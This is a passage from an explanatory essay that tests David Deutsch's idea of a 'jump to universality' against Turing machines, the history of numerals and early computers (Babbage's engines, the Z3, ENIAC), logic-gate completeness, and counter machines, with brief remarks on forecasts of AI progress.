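# Jumps to universality in computers and learning systems

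## What a jump to universality is supposed to be

A jump to universality occurs when one further change to a system with a limited repertoire enables it to do everything that any system of its kind can do. The physicist David Deutsch set out the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Computers are the standard example. A mechanical adding machine can only add, while a modern computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory. Deutsch holds that calculating machines improved while staying narrow until a single further improvement made them fully general, rather than becoming more general step by step.

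Deutsch and others have applied the idea to minds, and it also appears in debates about neural networks and the pace of AI progress. It is harder to assess in these cases because "universal" has an exact meaning for computers but often a loose one elsewhere.

### Machines that imitate machines

The exact meaning of universality goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an idealised computer now known as a Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The head is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The machine stops when the head enters the "halt" state.

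A machine called Flip has one working state, A, and three rules. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and moves right; if it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves right; if it reads a blank, it halts. Given the tape 011, it leaves 100. A second machine, U, has a tape that holds Flip's three rules in an agreed code, then Flip's current state, then 011 with a mark on the first digit. In each round, U reads the marked digit and the recorded state, goes back along the tape to the rule that matches both, then returns to overwrite the digit, move the mark one place right and update the state. After three rounds the data are 100, and in the fourth U finds the rule for a blank and halts. None of U's own rules is specific to flipping digits, so if the three rules on its tape were replaced with rules for adding one to a number, U would add one.

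U is a universal machine if this works for every Turing machine. Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *An Invitation to Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond*, write the condition as

$$u(\langle p_t, c \rangle) = t(c)$$

For every machine $t$, there is a program $p_t$ such that the universal machine $u$, given $p_t$ and any input $c$, produces exactly what $t$ produces from $c$ alone. Any system that can simulate every Turing machine, given unlimited memory and time, is Turing-complete, whether it is a programming language, a pattern of cells on a grid or a card game. A system that does some computation but cannot simulate every Turing machine is sub-universal.

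Universality brings with it questions that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. A yes-or-no question that covers infinitely many cases is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time; "is this number prime?" is decidable. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is undecidable. If a program H always solved it correctly, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. If D halts when run on its own text, then H output yes, so D loops forever. If D loops forever, then H output no, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

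The proof works because programs can serve as inputs to programs and because D reverses the answer. Gonda and De les Coves show that similar conditions are enough in a far wider setting. If a universal system takes programs of the same kind as its inputs, and some operation changes every possible output (as swapping yes and no does), there are behaviours that no system in the class can produce. The halting problem also gives a practical test, because a system is not Turing-complete if an algorithm can always tell whether its computations will finish. A programming language that guarantees that every program finishes is therefore sub-universal, whatever other features it has.

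Every physical computer has finite memory, so infinitely many programs are too large to fit on it. By that standard, nobody has ever built a universal machine, and no jump to universality has ever happened. The usual reply is that universality belongs to the design, and an owner can add memory without altering the design. By contrast, adding more wheels to an adding machine lets it do longer sums but doesn't enable it to play chess. Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, concede that every physical computer is in effect a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible configurations, but add that researchers do not model it that way because they want to understand the computations it performs. That seems right, but it means that the claim of a jump concerns an idealised version of the machine, and what the real one can do still depends on how much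 memory it has.

### Deutsch's thesis

Deutsch's evidence is largely historical. In his telling, writing systems, numerals and Charles Babbage's calculating engines each had a narrow repertoire until a small final improvement made them universal. He adds that all such jumps occur in digital systems, because only these allow the error correction that universality requires.

He also treats computational universality as a fact about physics, which is an unusual view among mathematicians. As he told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, visitors from Alpha Centauri could bring computers that are "faster and have more memory, but that's it". On the best physics now available, he argues, existing computers already mark the limit of what anything in the universe can compute. If so, the ladder has a top rung, and a machine that reaches it can afterwards improve only in speed and storage. (The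 picture is a little less tidy than this, since the book places quantum computers at a still higher level of universality.)

He writes that AI in the full sense will also arrive in "a jump to universality, starting from something much less powerful". He expects it to be a general-purpose explainer, as he thinks people are. He calls it a guess that every AI would be such an explainer, and he allows that there could be other levels of universality in between. He assumes there are none because the relevant attributes seem to have arrived together in humans, and because he knows of no plausible argument for separating them.

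Deutsch does not expect gradual improvements in chatbots to lead up to this event. In his view, imitating a human imperfectly, or only in specialised functions, is not a form of universality. Such imitation comes in degrees, and a system can get better at it without getting any closer to thinking. In its summary of one of his talks, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence puts this more bluntly: "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). His prediction is therefore hard to test from outside, because steady improvement on tasks does not count against it and a sudden improvement would not confirm it.

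### Three claims under one name

Discussions of a jump to universality often conflate three claims. The first is that no computer is partly universal. The second is that no learning procedure is partly universal, so each can learn either only its specialty or anything that is learnable. The third, which is supposed to follow, is that the performance of AI systems on actual tasks will rise in jumps. A related hypothesis in the literature on AI forecasting is that AI development will produce mostly inconsequential systems and then, abruptly, extremely capable ones. Ben Garfinkel coined the term "sudden emergence" for this hypothesis, according to the entry *Sudden emergence* in Issa Rice's wiki.

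Part of the claim about computers is true by definition, because a machine is either universal or not. *A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond* (Gonda, Reinhart and colleagues, 2023) orders Turing machines by which can simulate which, and a universal machine is one at the top of that order. The substance of Deutsch's thesis lies in two further claims that are not true by definition: that the last step to universality is short, and that it starts from far below. Some systems have considerable power without being universal, such as languages in which every program finishes, so there are intermediate levels between an adding machine and a computer. Whether designers pass through them on the way to universality can only be settled case by case.

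Even if the claim about computers is entirely correct, it concerns only expressivity, meaning what a system could compute under *some* setting of its program or parameters. A learner also needs a training procedure that can find such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computation. This is called learnability, and the existence of a good setting does not guarantee it. A new computer with an empty disk is already universal, but it learns nothing. The card game Magic: The Gathering and the video game Minecraft are also Turing-complete, and neither learns. Programs of every degree of breadth run on the same universal hardware, from a spam filter to a program that translates between a hundred languages. The hardware therefore cannot explain the differences among these programs, and its universality is no reason to think that breadth cannot increase gradually.

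Deutsch's own argument for AGI is consistent with this gap. In an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he reasons that AGI must be possible because computation is universal: a program can in principle emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do, and brains are physical objects. This is a claim about expressivity, that some possible program thinks. In the same passage he writes that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. Computers had been universal for nearly all of that time, so he did not think universal hardware was enough to produce general intelligence. The article predates the current generation of language models, and many people would now dispute his assessment of the field's progress.

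Capability, meaning what a particular system does in practice as measured on tasks, is even further removed from universality. Imitating another machine need not be slow. Cotler and Rezchikov cite a classical construction in which a universal machine reproduces $T$ steps of another machine's work in roughly $T \log T$ steps of its own. But if the imitated program takes a billion years, the universal machine takes even longer. A narrow device built for one job can easily beat a universal one at that job, and making a machine universal may not improve its performance at all on the tasks that customers bring.

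A test score cannot by itself establish that a system is universal, because universality concerns infinitely many inputs and any test has a finite number of questions. A simple table of answers would get them all right, though it is about as far from universal as a system can be. Scores can also jump without the system becoming universal, for instance when a task gives no credit until every step is correct.

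The three claims could still be linked, but only with extra premises. One could argue that once a learner can build new concepts out of its earlier ones, with no teacher to correct it, it will start improving quickly at everything. This argument is serious and might be true of some systems, but it is about how learning proceeds and depends very little on the universality of computers.

### Universal for which class, and through which encoding

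A system is universal only relative to a class of systems and a permitted way of translating between them. Changing either can change whether the system counts as universal.

The framework of Gonda and colleagues makes both explicit. It begins with a set of *targets*, the systems one wants to imitate, such as all Turing machines. *Contexts* are the inputs on which targets act, and an evaluation rule assigns a behaviour to each target in each context. A *simulator* consists of a set of programs and two maps. The *compiler* picks the target that will run each program, and the *context reduction* combines the program with the original input. A simulator is universal if every target has a program that reproduces its behaviour in every context. For the machine U above, the compiler always picks U, so all the programming happens in the context reduction, which writes Flip's rules on the tape next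 to the data.

The framework also covers cases that look nothing like computing. Physicists use spin systems, collections of interacting variables that each have a few possible values, as simple models of magnets and other complex matter. One family of them, the two-dimensional Ising model with fields, can reproduce the energies of any spin system. Gonda and De les Coves explain why such a universal family must be infinite. Each spin system has finitely many possible energies, so some system in any finite collection has the most, and one can always construct a spin system with more. Deutsch's picture fits this case only in part. As he would expect, no finite collection of special cases becomes universal, but each addition can extend what the collection covers, so there is plenty of gradual progress below the threshold.

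A system can also be universal in a trivial way. The set of all Turing machines can do whatever any Turing machine does simply because it contains them all. Gonda and colleagues call this set the trivial simulator and prove that a single universal machine is, in a precise sense, strictly more parsimonious. They have not proved the same for the Ising model.

An easier way to cheat is to hide the computation in the translation between machines. Showing that one machine simulates another requires an encoder, which turns configurations of the imitated machine into configurations of the imitator, and a decoder, which turns them back. Cotler and Rezchikov describe a machine that only appends a 1 to its tape at every step. The encoder writes down a starting configuration $s$ of a universal machine, followed by a 0. After $k$ steps the tape holds $s$, the 0 and $k$ ones. The decoder counts the appended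 ones, runs the universal machine for $k$ steps from $s$, and outputs the resulting configuration. The decoded tape therefore matches the universal machine at every step. Under a definition that puts no limits on the decoder, the appending machine is universal, even though the decoder does all the computing.

Cotler and Rezchikov exclude the tally machine by bounding the decoder's running time in terms of the length of its answer. If the universal machine stays in a configuration that never changes, the answer stays the same length, but the decoder has to read more and more ones. Requiring both machines to halt together would also exclude the example, but Cotler and Rezchikov want a definition that applies to continuous physical systems, where halting has no natural meaning. They conclude more generally that the encoder and decoder must be computationally simpler than the system one claims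 to simulate, because otherwise the simulation gives no information about the simulator. The same worry arises, less formally, whenever a person has to phrase a problem cleverly for a system and then interpret its output.

Whether a system is universal can also depend on which honest encoding is used. Mathematicians have constructed smooth, area-preserving maps (rules that move the points of a region around without stretching or shrinking any area) that simulate a universal Turing machine exactly, provided each configuration of the machine corresponds to a single exact point. Cotler and Rezchikov instead require each configuration to correspond to a small patch, so that a slight error in the starting point does no harm. Under that requirement, an area-preserving map on a finite region cannot even count upwards forever, because it would need infinitely many separate patches, each carried into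 the next. The patches could never shrink, so a finite area has no room for them. Cotler and Rezchikov also prove that some other smooth maps meet the requirement, but it allows the patches to become smaller and smaller in some places. With a fixed amount of noise everywhere, a system of this type behaves essentially like a finite-state machine. Deutsch's condition about error correction therefore matters a good deal, since whether a system is universal can depend on how much error it must tolerate.

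Specialists have not settled on a definition of universality for some systems. *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, by Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel, reports that there is no consensus for cellular automata (grids of cells that all update by one local rule), and that the many definitions in use pick out different classes of universal systems. The paper proposes a definition that does not use encoders and decoders. It counts a system as universal if questions about the system's long-run behaviour are as hard as the halting problem. These questions concern whole sets of starting configurations, again so that small errors do not matter. The definition agrees with the classical one for Turing machines but is new for cellular automata, so the same automaton may be universal under one definition and not under another.

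## Alphabets, numerals and calculating machines

Deutsch's examples of jumps begin with writing and numerals, thousands of years before computers. His definition, which Nat Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity* reproduce, requires only that a system become "universal in some domain". The examples differ in their domain and in the evidence that the change was sudden.

### Writing and numerals

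In a writing system made of word signs, scribes can write a new word only by adding a new sign, so at any given time the system covers only the words that already have signs. The letters of an alphabet stand for sounds, and a few dozen of them can spell every word that speakers could form from those sounds. These include words that nobody has yet spoken, as Fourmilab points out in a review of Deutsch's book. An alphabet is therefore universal for words built from one stock of sounds, but not for speech, since it leaves out most of what a speaker conveys by tone of voice.

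Some writing systems also fall between word signs and alphabets. Egyptian scribes mixed word signs with signs for sounds, and Japanese kana, which mostly represent whole syllables, can spell any Japanese word without being an alphabet. The important change was to write sounds rather than words, and scribes could make it bit by bit. Deutsch also mentions that some historians think unknown predecessors of the Phoenicians were the only people to conceive of the alphabet independently, and that all later alphabets descend from theirs or were inspired by it. If so, the last step was small but hard to think of, and alphabets provide one independent case of a jump rather than dozens.

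Roman numerals have a similar limit. The largest basic symbol is M, for 1,000, so eight million takes eight thousand Ms. Adding a symbol for a million would help, but writers would still have to repeat the highest symbol to tally larger numbers. Positional numerals remove this limit by making a digit's value depend on its place. Ten symbols are then enough to write any whole number, and eight million takes seven digits.

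"Universal" means something weaker here than it does for computers. Tally marks can already represent every whole number, and the positional rule only makes large numbers shorter to write. A tally grows in proportion to the number, while a positional numeral grows with its logarithm. Deutsch accordingly says that the older systems were not universal for arithmetic "without tallying". Universality in Turing's sense does not depend on this kind of efficiency. The domain is also limited to whole numbers. Fractions need a further device, such as the decimal point, and even then one third has no finite decimal form.

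Europeans were slow to take up the new system. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Writing Changes Mathematical Thought* (2026), Hindu-Arabic numerals reached them largely through merchant communities and displaced Roman numerals only in the 15th and 16th centuries. Stephen Chrisomalis, discussing his book *Reckonings* on the site CaMP Anthropology, adds that for a long time nobody in Western Europe seems to have complained in writing that Roman numerals were inefficient. One likely reason is that people calculated on an abacus, whose columns already worked by position, and used the numerals to record the results.

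### Babbage's two engines

Calculating machines are a better test of the thesis, because for them "universal" has its exact meaning. Charles Babbage conceived his first Difference Engine in 1821, to calculate and print mathematical tables. It used the method of finite differences, which reduces the tabulation of a polynomial to addition. For $x^2 + x + 41$, the gaps between successive values are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2:

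| $x$ | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |

The operator sets the top row by hand. The machine produces each later row without multiplying. It adds the first difference to the value and the second difference to the first difference, so 41 + 2 gives 43 and 2 + 2 gives 4.

Each extra column of differences lets the machine tabulate polynomials one degree higher. Swade reports in *Automatic Computation* that the 1830 plan had six of these columns, and that Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed in the late 1840s, could tabulate any seventh-order polynomial. Over a short range, polynomials also approximate sines, logarithms and most other functions that astronomers and navigators wanted. The machine could therefore tabulate many functions, and Babbage could gradually extend its range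 by adding columns. But it did every job by repeated addition from preset values, which is why Swade classes it as a calculator.

Babbage also considered extending the Difference Engine by gearing a wheel in one column to a wheel in another, so that single digits of a result would influence later results. The machine would then generate series for which nobody had a formula. To solve equations, an operator could crank until a bell announced that the result column had reached zero, then read off the number of turns. If the equation had no solution, the cranking would never end. The operator had to decide when to stop, because the mechanism could not make a decision that depended on a result.

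The Analytical Engine, which Babbage began to design in 1834, could make such decisions itself. It had a "store" for numbers and a "mill" that operated on them. Punched cards specified which operation the mill should perform, where in the store to find the numbers and where to put the answer. The engine also had conditional control, so an intermediate result could determine what it did next. It needed this even for division. To divide 7 by 2, the mill subtracts 2 until the result turns negative, adds 2 back, and records three successful subtractions as the first digit. It then multiplies the remainder, 1, by ten and repeats the process to get 5, for an answer of 3.5.

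Another set of cards made the engine repeat a group of operations a fixed number of times. A machine with only such loops would finish every program, so it would not be universal. Conditional control removes this restriction if the machine can return to earlier cards until some result appears, with no limit on the number of repeats.

Swade regards the Analytical Engine as the essential transition from calculation to general-purpose computation, which fits Deutsch's account. But the step was not small. According to Swade, Babbage made a series of largely undocumented moves over an intensely creative period, and the result was a different machine rather than a slightly modified Difference Engine. He never built it, so the jump to universality happened only in the design.

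### Zuse's Z3

Konrad Zuse built the Z3 in Berlin between 1938 and 1941. It read arithmetical instructions from a punched tape and carried them out in order, with no way to skip or choose among them. It was therefore programmable but, by the usual criteria, not universal. According to the web page *Zuse Z3*, Zuse knew that conditional programs might be useful and had written about them, but did not need them for his own work.

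Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, proved that it was universal in principle, apart from its limited memory. The operator glues the ends of the tape together, so that the program runs in a loop. Where an ordinary program would choose one of several sections of code, the Z3 carries out all of them and uses arithmetic to discard the unwanted results. An instruction to replace $a$ with the result of some operation on $b$ and $c$ becomes

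$$a \leftarrow t\,a + (1-t)(b \;\text{op}\; c)$$

The variable $a$ keeps its old value when $t$ is 1 and takes the new one when $t$ is 0. The program must therefore set $t$ to 0 in the wanted section and 1 in all the others, again without branching. If $z$ is the number of the wanted section and $j$ the number of the current one, the program calculates $d = (z-j)^2$ and then $d/(d - 0.001)$. This equals 0 if the numbers match and slightly more than 1 if they don't. Adding 65,536 and subtracting it again removes the excess, because the Z3 keeps only 16 binary places.

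Simulating a Turing machine also requires the program to look up a memory cell whose address it has just calculated, which the Z3 could not do directly. In Rojas's construction, the program reads every cell in the relevant stretch of memory and keeps only the one it needs. To stop the loop, Rojas gives the halting state the number 0 and has the program divide 0 by the number of the current state at the start of each round. On reaching the halting state, the Z3 attempts 0/0, which is undefined, and stops with a warning lamp.

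The Z3 performs every step itself, so the computing is not hidden in the encoder or decoder. But the method is extremely slow, and Rojas accepts that nobody would program the machine this way. He explains the surprising result by noting that multiplication and division already involve decisions inside the hardware, which his method makes available to the programmer. A year earlier, in *Conditional Branching is not Necessary for Universal Computation in von Neumann Computers*, Rojas had shown that four simple instructions are enough for universality without conditional branching if a program can modify itself. Programs on the Z3 could not modify themselves, because they were stored on a tape outside the machine's memory.

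The limit on memory matters here because adding memory can require changes to the processor or the program. Some of Deutsch's readers have raised the finite-memory objection in online discussions. Rojas gives the usual reply that an owner can add more memory, but he notes that the processor must be able to address it. A processor with 16-bit addresses can refer to only 65,536 locations, so going beyond that requires changing the processor too. On the Z3, more memory would require a longer program tape, because the program has to refer to every cell.

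### Colossus and ENIAC

In a passage that Cooper (2015) quotes and disputes in *The Machine as Data*, Deutsch writes that three machines of the 1940s, Colossus, ENIAC and Zuse's machine, had all the technology a universal computer needs, but that "none of them was quite configured for this". Colossus, a British machine, was only ever used to break codes, and Allied bombing destroyed Zuse's machine. ENIAC, an American machine built to solve the equations needed to aim large guns, was used after the war for weather forecasting and the hydrogen bomb project, and Deutsch counts this as its jump to universality.

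Rojas's proof contradicts this account for the Z3, at least in principle. ENIAC could already choose its next step based on a result, but at first its staff had to set up each new problem with cables and switches. They converted it to follow coded instructions in 1948, and it produced its first weather forecasts in 1950. Its users therefore took several years to use its generality.

Cooper objects that Deutsch underestimates the role of logic. He accepts that Colossus and the other machines may well have been Turing-complete, but reserves "universal" for a machine that handles programs and data in the same way, and so can take in a description of another machine and act on it. He argues that this property "needs to be built in" and does not arise by accident. Universality arrived in 1941 by Rojas's criterion, and with computers that store their programs in memory by Cooper's. *The birth of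 the Z3*, a post on a computing-history mailing list, points to a table that compares early machines on several separate features, including conditional branching, self-modifying programs and indirect addressing. If designers added these one at a time, the date of the jump depends on which feature a historian treats as decisive.

Some of the earlier machines were useful without being universal. Any sub-universal machine covers a tiny part of what computers can calculate, but Colossus was valuable because it did one job quickly. The Difference Engine's usefulness is less clear. It had a wide repertoire, but Swade notes that experts in England, Sweden and France rejected it as a practical way of making tables.

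### Why only digital systems

Deutsch expects jumps only in digital systems because errors accumulate in analogue ones. The blog post *Error Correction is the Beginning of Infinity* (2012) explains that an analogue computer represents a number by a continuous quantity, such as a length or a voltage, which heat or electrical noise can disturb. If each multiplication makes a result 0.1 per cent too large, a thousand multiplications in a row make it about 2.7 times its correct value. Greater precision may not help for long. Deutsch notes in his essay *It from Qubit* that small differences between classical physical states typically grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, a starting value a thousand times more precise allows only about ten more steps before the error reaches the same size.

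A digital machine treats a range of physical states as one value and keeps returning to the middle of that range. Babbage had to engineer this, because a gear wheel can stop between two digits. In Difference Engine No. 2, a wedge slides between the teeth of each wheel at set points in the cycle and nudges the wheel back into place. If the wheel is more than 2¼ degrees out, the wedge strikes a tooth and the engine jams. Without the wedge, a wheel that drifted half a degree per operation would pass that limit after five operations.

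The argument gives a good reason why long computations need error correction, but it does not explain jumps. The Difference Engine was digital and corrected its errors, yet it was still only a calculator. Digital operation was also a matter of degree in Babbage's designs. His earlier engine used a sprung arm that made the wheels less likely to stop between digits but did not prevent it.

Theoretical work gives some support to Deutsch's view of analogue machines. Hornischer (2025) finds that there is no notion of universality for them comparable to the digital one. Hornischer treats them as dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to a rule) and identifies four senses in which one could be universal. A universal system exists if the rule may allow several next states, but not if it always fixes a single one. However, this obstacle seems to be mathematical and separate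 from the accumulation of errors.

### Jumps in other technologies

Deutsch chose his examples to illustrate a thesis, so they are weak evidence of how common jumps are. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress across many technologies to inform forecasts about AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend an advance arrived. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

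AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. In 12 trends (32 per cent), a researcher judged a discontinuity of at least a hundred years to be "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend. The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey on the forum LessWrong, classed 12 of 50 technologies as having involved a "big" discontinuity.

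These measurements depend heavily on the choice of trend line. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier data on warships better. None of the case studies covers early computers. Neither chess programs nor AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, showed a discontinuity of more than ten years, although the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

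Some jumps came from measures that only counted results past a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, crossed the ocean about four times faster than the fastest passenger liners. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could set a record for the crossing until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, so the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed at once.

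## Logic gates and counter machines: adding one part at a time

Early computers are hard to use as evidence for a jump to universality because their designers changed several features at once. Logic gates and counter machines are simple enough that mathematicians can add one part at a time and work out exactly what each contributes.

### Universal sets of gates

A logic gate takes one or more inputs, each 0 or 1, and produces one output, also 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, NOT reverses its single input, and XOR outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Designers wire gates together into circuits that compute more complicated functions. Three inputs can form eight patterns, and a function may output 0 or 1 for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ functions of three inputs. A set of gates is universal if circuits built from it can compute every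 function of any fixed number of inputs. This kind of universality is weaker than Turing-completeness, because each circuit has a fixed number of inputs and always finishes.

The logician Emil Post published a complete account of the subject in 1941. By his criterion, a set of gates is universal unless all its gates share at least one of five properties. In the table, "constants" are gates that always output 0 or always output 1, and "majority" outputs the value that most of its three inputs have.

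| Property | Meaning | Examples | Three-input functions that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-preserving | All-0 inputs give 0 | AND, OR, XOR | 128 |
| 1-preserving | All-1 inputs give 1 | AND, OR | 128 |
| Monotone | Changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0 | AND, OR, constants | 20 |
| Self-dual | Reversing every input reverses the output | NOT, majority | 16 |
| Affine | Changing a given input either always changes the output or never does | XOR, NOT, constants | 16 |

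If every gate in a circuit has one of these properties, the whole circuit has it too. For example, in a circuit of AND and OR gates, changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes any gate's output from 1 to 0, so no such circuit can compute NOT, however large it is.

The other half of the criterion is more surprising. If a set has at least one gate without each property, a designer can build everything else in three steps:

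1. Some gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0. Connecting one signal to all its inputs produces either NOT or the constant 1. In the same way, a gate that outputs 0 when all its inputs are 1 produces either NOT or the constant 0. The designer now has NOT or both constants.
2. Each of these leads to the other. A non-monotone gate has an input that lowers the output when it rises, for some setting of the other inputs. Constants can hold the others at that setting, which leaves NOT. Conversely, a gate that is not self-dual gives the same output for some pattern and its reverse. Feeding it a signal where the pattern has 1 and the reversed signal where it has 0 produces a constant, and NOT supplies the other constant.
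3. Holding all but two inputs of a non-affine gate at suitable constants leaves an AND gate, perhaps with some signals reversed. NOT undoes the reversals, and AND and NOT together can compute any function.

NAND, which is AND with its output reversed, has none of the five properties, so circuits made only of NAND gates can compute all 256 functions of three inputs. A gate is universal by itself if it outputs 1 when all inputs are 0, outputs 0 when all inputs are 1, and is not self-dual. Only NAND and NOR (OR with its output reversed) meet these conditions among the 16 two-input functions, but 56 of the 256 three-input functions do, and the share approaches a quarter as the number of inputs grows.

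### How big the last step is

With AND, OR and the constants, a designer can compute exactly the 20 monotone functions of three inputs. Adding NOT or any other non-monotone gate raises the total to all 256. There is therefore no intermediate set, which matches Deutsch's description of a jump to universality.

But the size of the last step can depend on the order in which the parts arrive. XOR, AND and the constant 1 form a universal set, and a designer who adds them one at a time can compute the following numbers of three-input functions:

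| Order | One part | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, constant 1, AND | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| AND, constant 1, XOR | 7 | 8 | 256 |
| XOR, AND, constant 1 | 8 | 128 | 256 |

In the last row, the final part only doubles the repertoire, and the designer could have done without it by holding a spare input at 1. The difference between the routes grows with the number of inputs. For ten inputs, XOR and the constant 1 give 2,048 of the $2^{1024}$ possible functions, while XOR and AND give half of all the possible functions. Deutsch's claim that the last step starts from far below universality is therefore true of some routes to this universal set, but not of the one that adds the constant 1 last.

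These totals also assume an unlimited supply of every gate. The mathematician Andrey Markov proved in the 1950s that two NOT gates are enough for any function of three inputs if AND and OR gates are unlimited. With one NOT gate, a designer can compute more than the 20 monotone functions but not all 256, so the set of computable functions grows in stages as NOT gates are added. Even with a universal set of gates, circuits can be large. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions of $n$ inputs need roughly $2^n/n$ gates.

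Post mapped every class of functions that a set of gates can generate. This map, Post's lattice, contains infinitely many classes below universality, and they do not form a single sequence from weakest to strongest. One infinite family starts with a gate that outputs 1 only when $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0. Any circuit made from this gate has some input that is 1 whenever the output is 1. Adding the three-input majority gate weakens this guarantee. Any two input patterns that produce a 1 still have an input that is 1 in both, but three patterns may not, as 110, 101 and 011 show for the majority gate itself. Adding an "at least three of four" gate instead preserves the guarantee for any three patterns but not for four, and the family continues indefinitely with "at least four of five" and so on.

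Quantum computers provide a contrast. Describing $n$ quantum bits can take $2^n$ numbers, which soon becomes too many for an ordinary computer to handle. Yet by the Gottesman–Knill theorem, an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit of Clifford gates, a standard set that includes a quantum form of XOR, if the quantum bits start as plain 0s and 1s. Tracking them takes only about $2n^2$ ordinary bits. On ordinary data, Clifford gates compute only affine functions, so they are weaker than NAND. Adding any gate from outside the set, most often one called T, lets circuits approximate every quantum operation as closely as desired. This one addition takes the system from less powerful than an ordinary computer to something that most researchers believe no ordinary computer can efficiently simulate. Simulation still gets harder gradually, because the best known methods slow down exponentially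 with the number of T gates, and a circuit with only a few of them remains easy to simulate.

### Finite automata, stacks and tapes

Unlike a circuit, which has a fixed number of inputs, a machine can accept input of any length. The simplest such machine is a finite automaton, which reads its input once from left to right and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Two states are enough to tell whether the input has an even number of 1s. But no finite automaton can check whether the input consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. An automaton with $k$ states must reach the same state after two different numbers of 0s between 0 and $k$, and it cannot distinguish them afterwards.

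A pushdown automaton also has a stack, from which it can remove only the most recent item. It can check that a run of 0s is followed by an equal number of 1s by storing each 0 and removing one for every 1, and it can check that brackets match in the same way. However, it cannot check for equal numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s in that order, because comparing the 0s with the 1s empties the stack before the 2s arrive.

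A second stack makes the machine Turing-complete, because it can then simulate a Turing machine. One stack holds the tape to the left of the head, and the other holds the head's square and everything to its right. To move the head, the machine takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other. With no stack or only one, the machine is not universal, and a third stack adds nothing to what it can compute.

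Adding other parts gives other intermediate levels of computing power, such as the linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is only as long as its input. It can check for equal numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s and recognise prime numbers, but it is not universal. With $q$ states, $s$ symbols and $n$ squares, it has at most $q \times n \times s^n$ configurations, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration and will never stop.

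### Two counters

A counter is simpler than a stack. It holds a whole number, and the machine can only add 1, subtract 1 or test whether the number is zero. Minsky (1961) proved in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag" and other Topics in Theory* that a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine. A common version of the proof starts from the two stacks.

The machine can store each stack as a number by reading its contents in binary, with the top item as the last digit. Adding a 0 to the stack doubles the number, and adding a 1 doubles it and adds one. Removing the top item halves the number, and the remainder is the digit removed. For example, if the tape holds 1011 and the head is on the third square, the part to the left is 10, which is binary for 2. The rest, read with the head's square as the last digit, is 11, or 3. If the rule is to replace a 1 with a 0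 and move right, the machine halves 3 to get 1, with a remainder of 1, which is the digit under the head. It then doubles 2 to get 4, which records the new 0. The tape now holds 1001, with the head on the last square.

To double the number in a counter, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and adds 2 to a spare counter until the original reaches zero, then moves the result back. To halve the number, it subtracts 2 and adds 1 instead. Three counters are therefore enough, two for the stacks and one spare.

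To reduce three counters to two, the machine packs their values $x$, $y$ and $z$ into the single number $2^x 3^y 5^z$ and uses the second counter for intermediate values. Doubling the packed number adds 1 to $x$, and dividing it by 3 subtracts 1 from $y$. If the packed number is not divisible by 5, $z$ is zero. In the example, the packed number goes from $2^2 \times 3^3 = 108$ to $2^4 \times 3^1 = 48$. The University of Edinburgh's *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* gives short programs for these operations, each of which uses a zero test to detect when a transfer between counters is finished.

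A stack of twenty 1s, read as a binary number, is about a million, so the packed number has more than 300,000 digits. The machine must count through it one unit at a time. According to the Edinburgh notes, a universal machine built this way has "zilch chance of doing anything useful in the lifetime of the universe".

A machine with only one counter cannot be universal, because an algorithm can always tell whether it will halt. Suppose its program has $k$ instructions. While the counter is above zero, every zero test has the same result, so each instruction determines the next. Within $k$ steps the machine halts, reaches zero or starts repeating a cycle of instructions. If the cycle lowers the counter overall, the counter will eventually reach zero. If it doesn't, and the counter stays above zero for one full round, the machine will run forever. If the counter reaches zero more than $k$ times,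 it must have done so twice with the same instruction due next, so the machine will also run forever. The algorithm only has to check which of these cases applies.

This limit depends on the instructions as well as the number of counters. Minsky also proved that a single number is enough if the machine can multiply and divide it by fixed numbers and detect when a division is not exact.

### Plain and coded inputs

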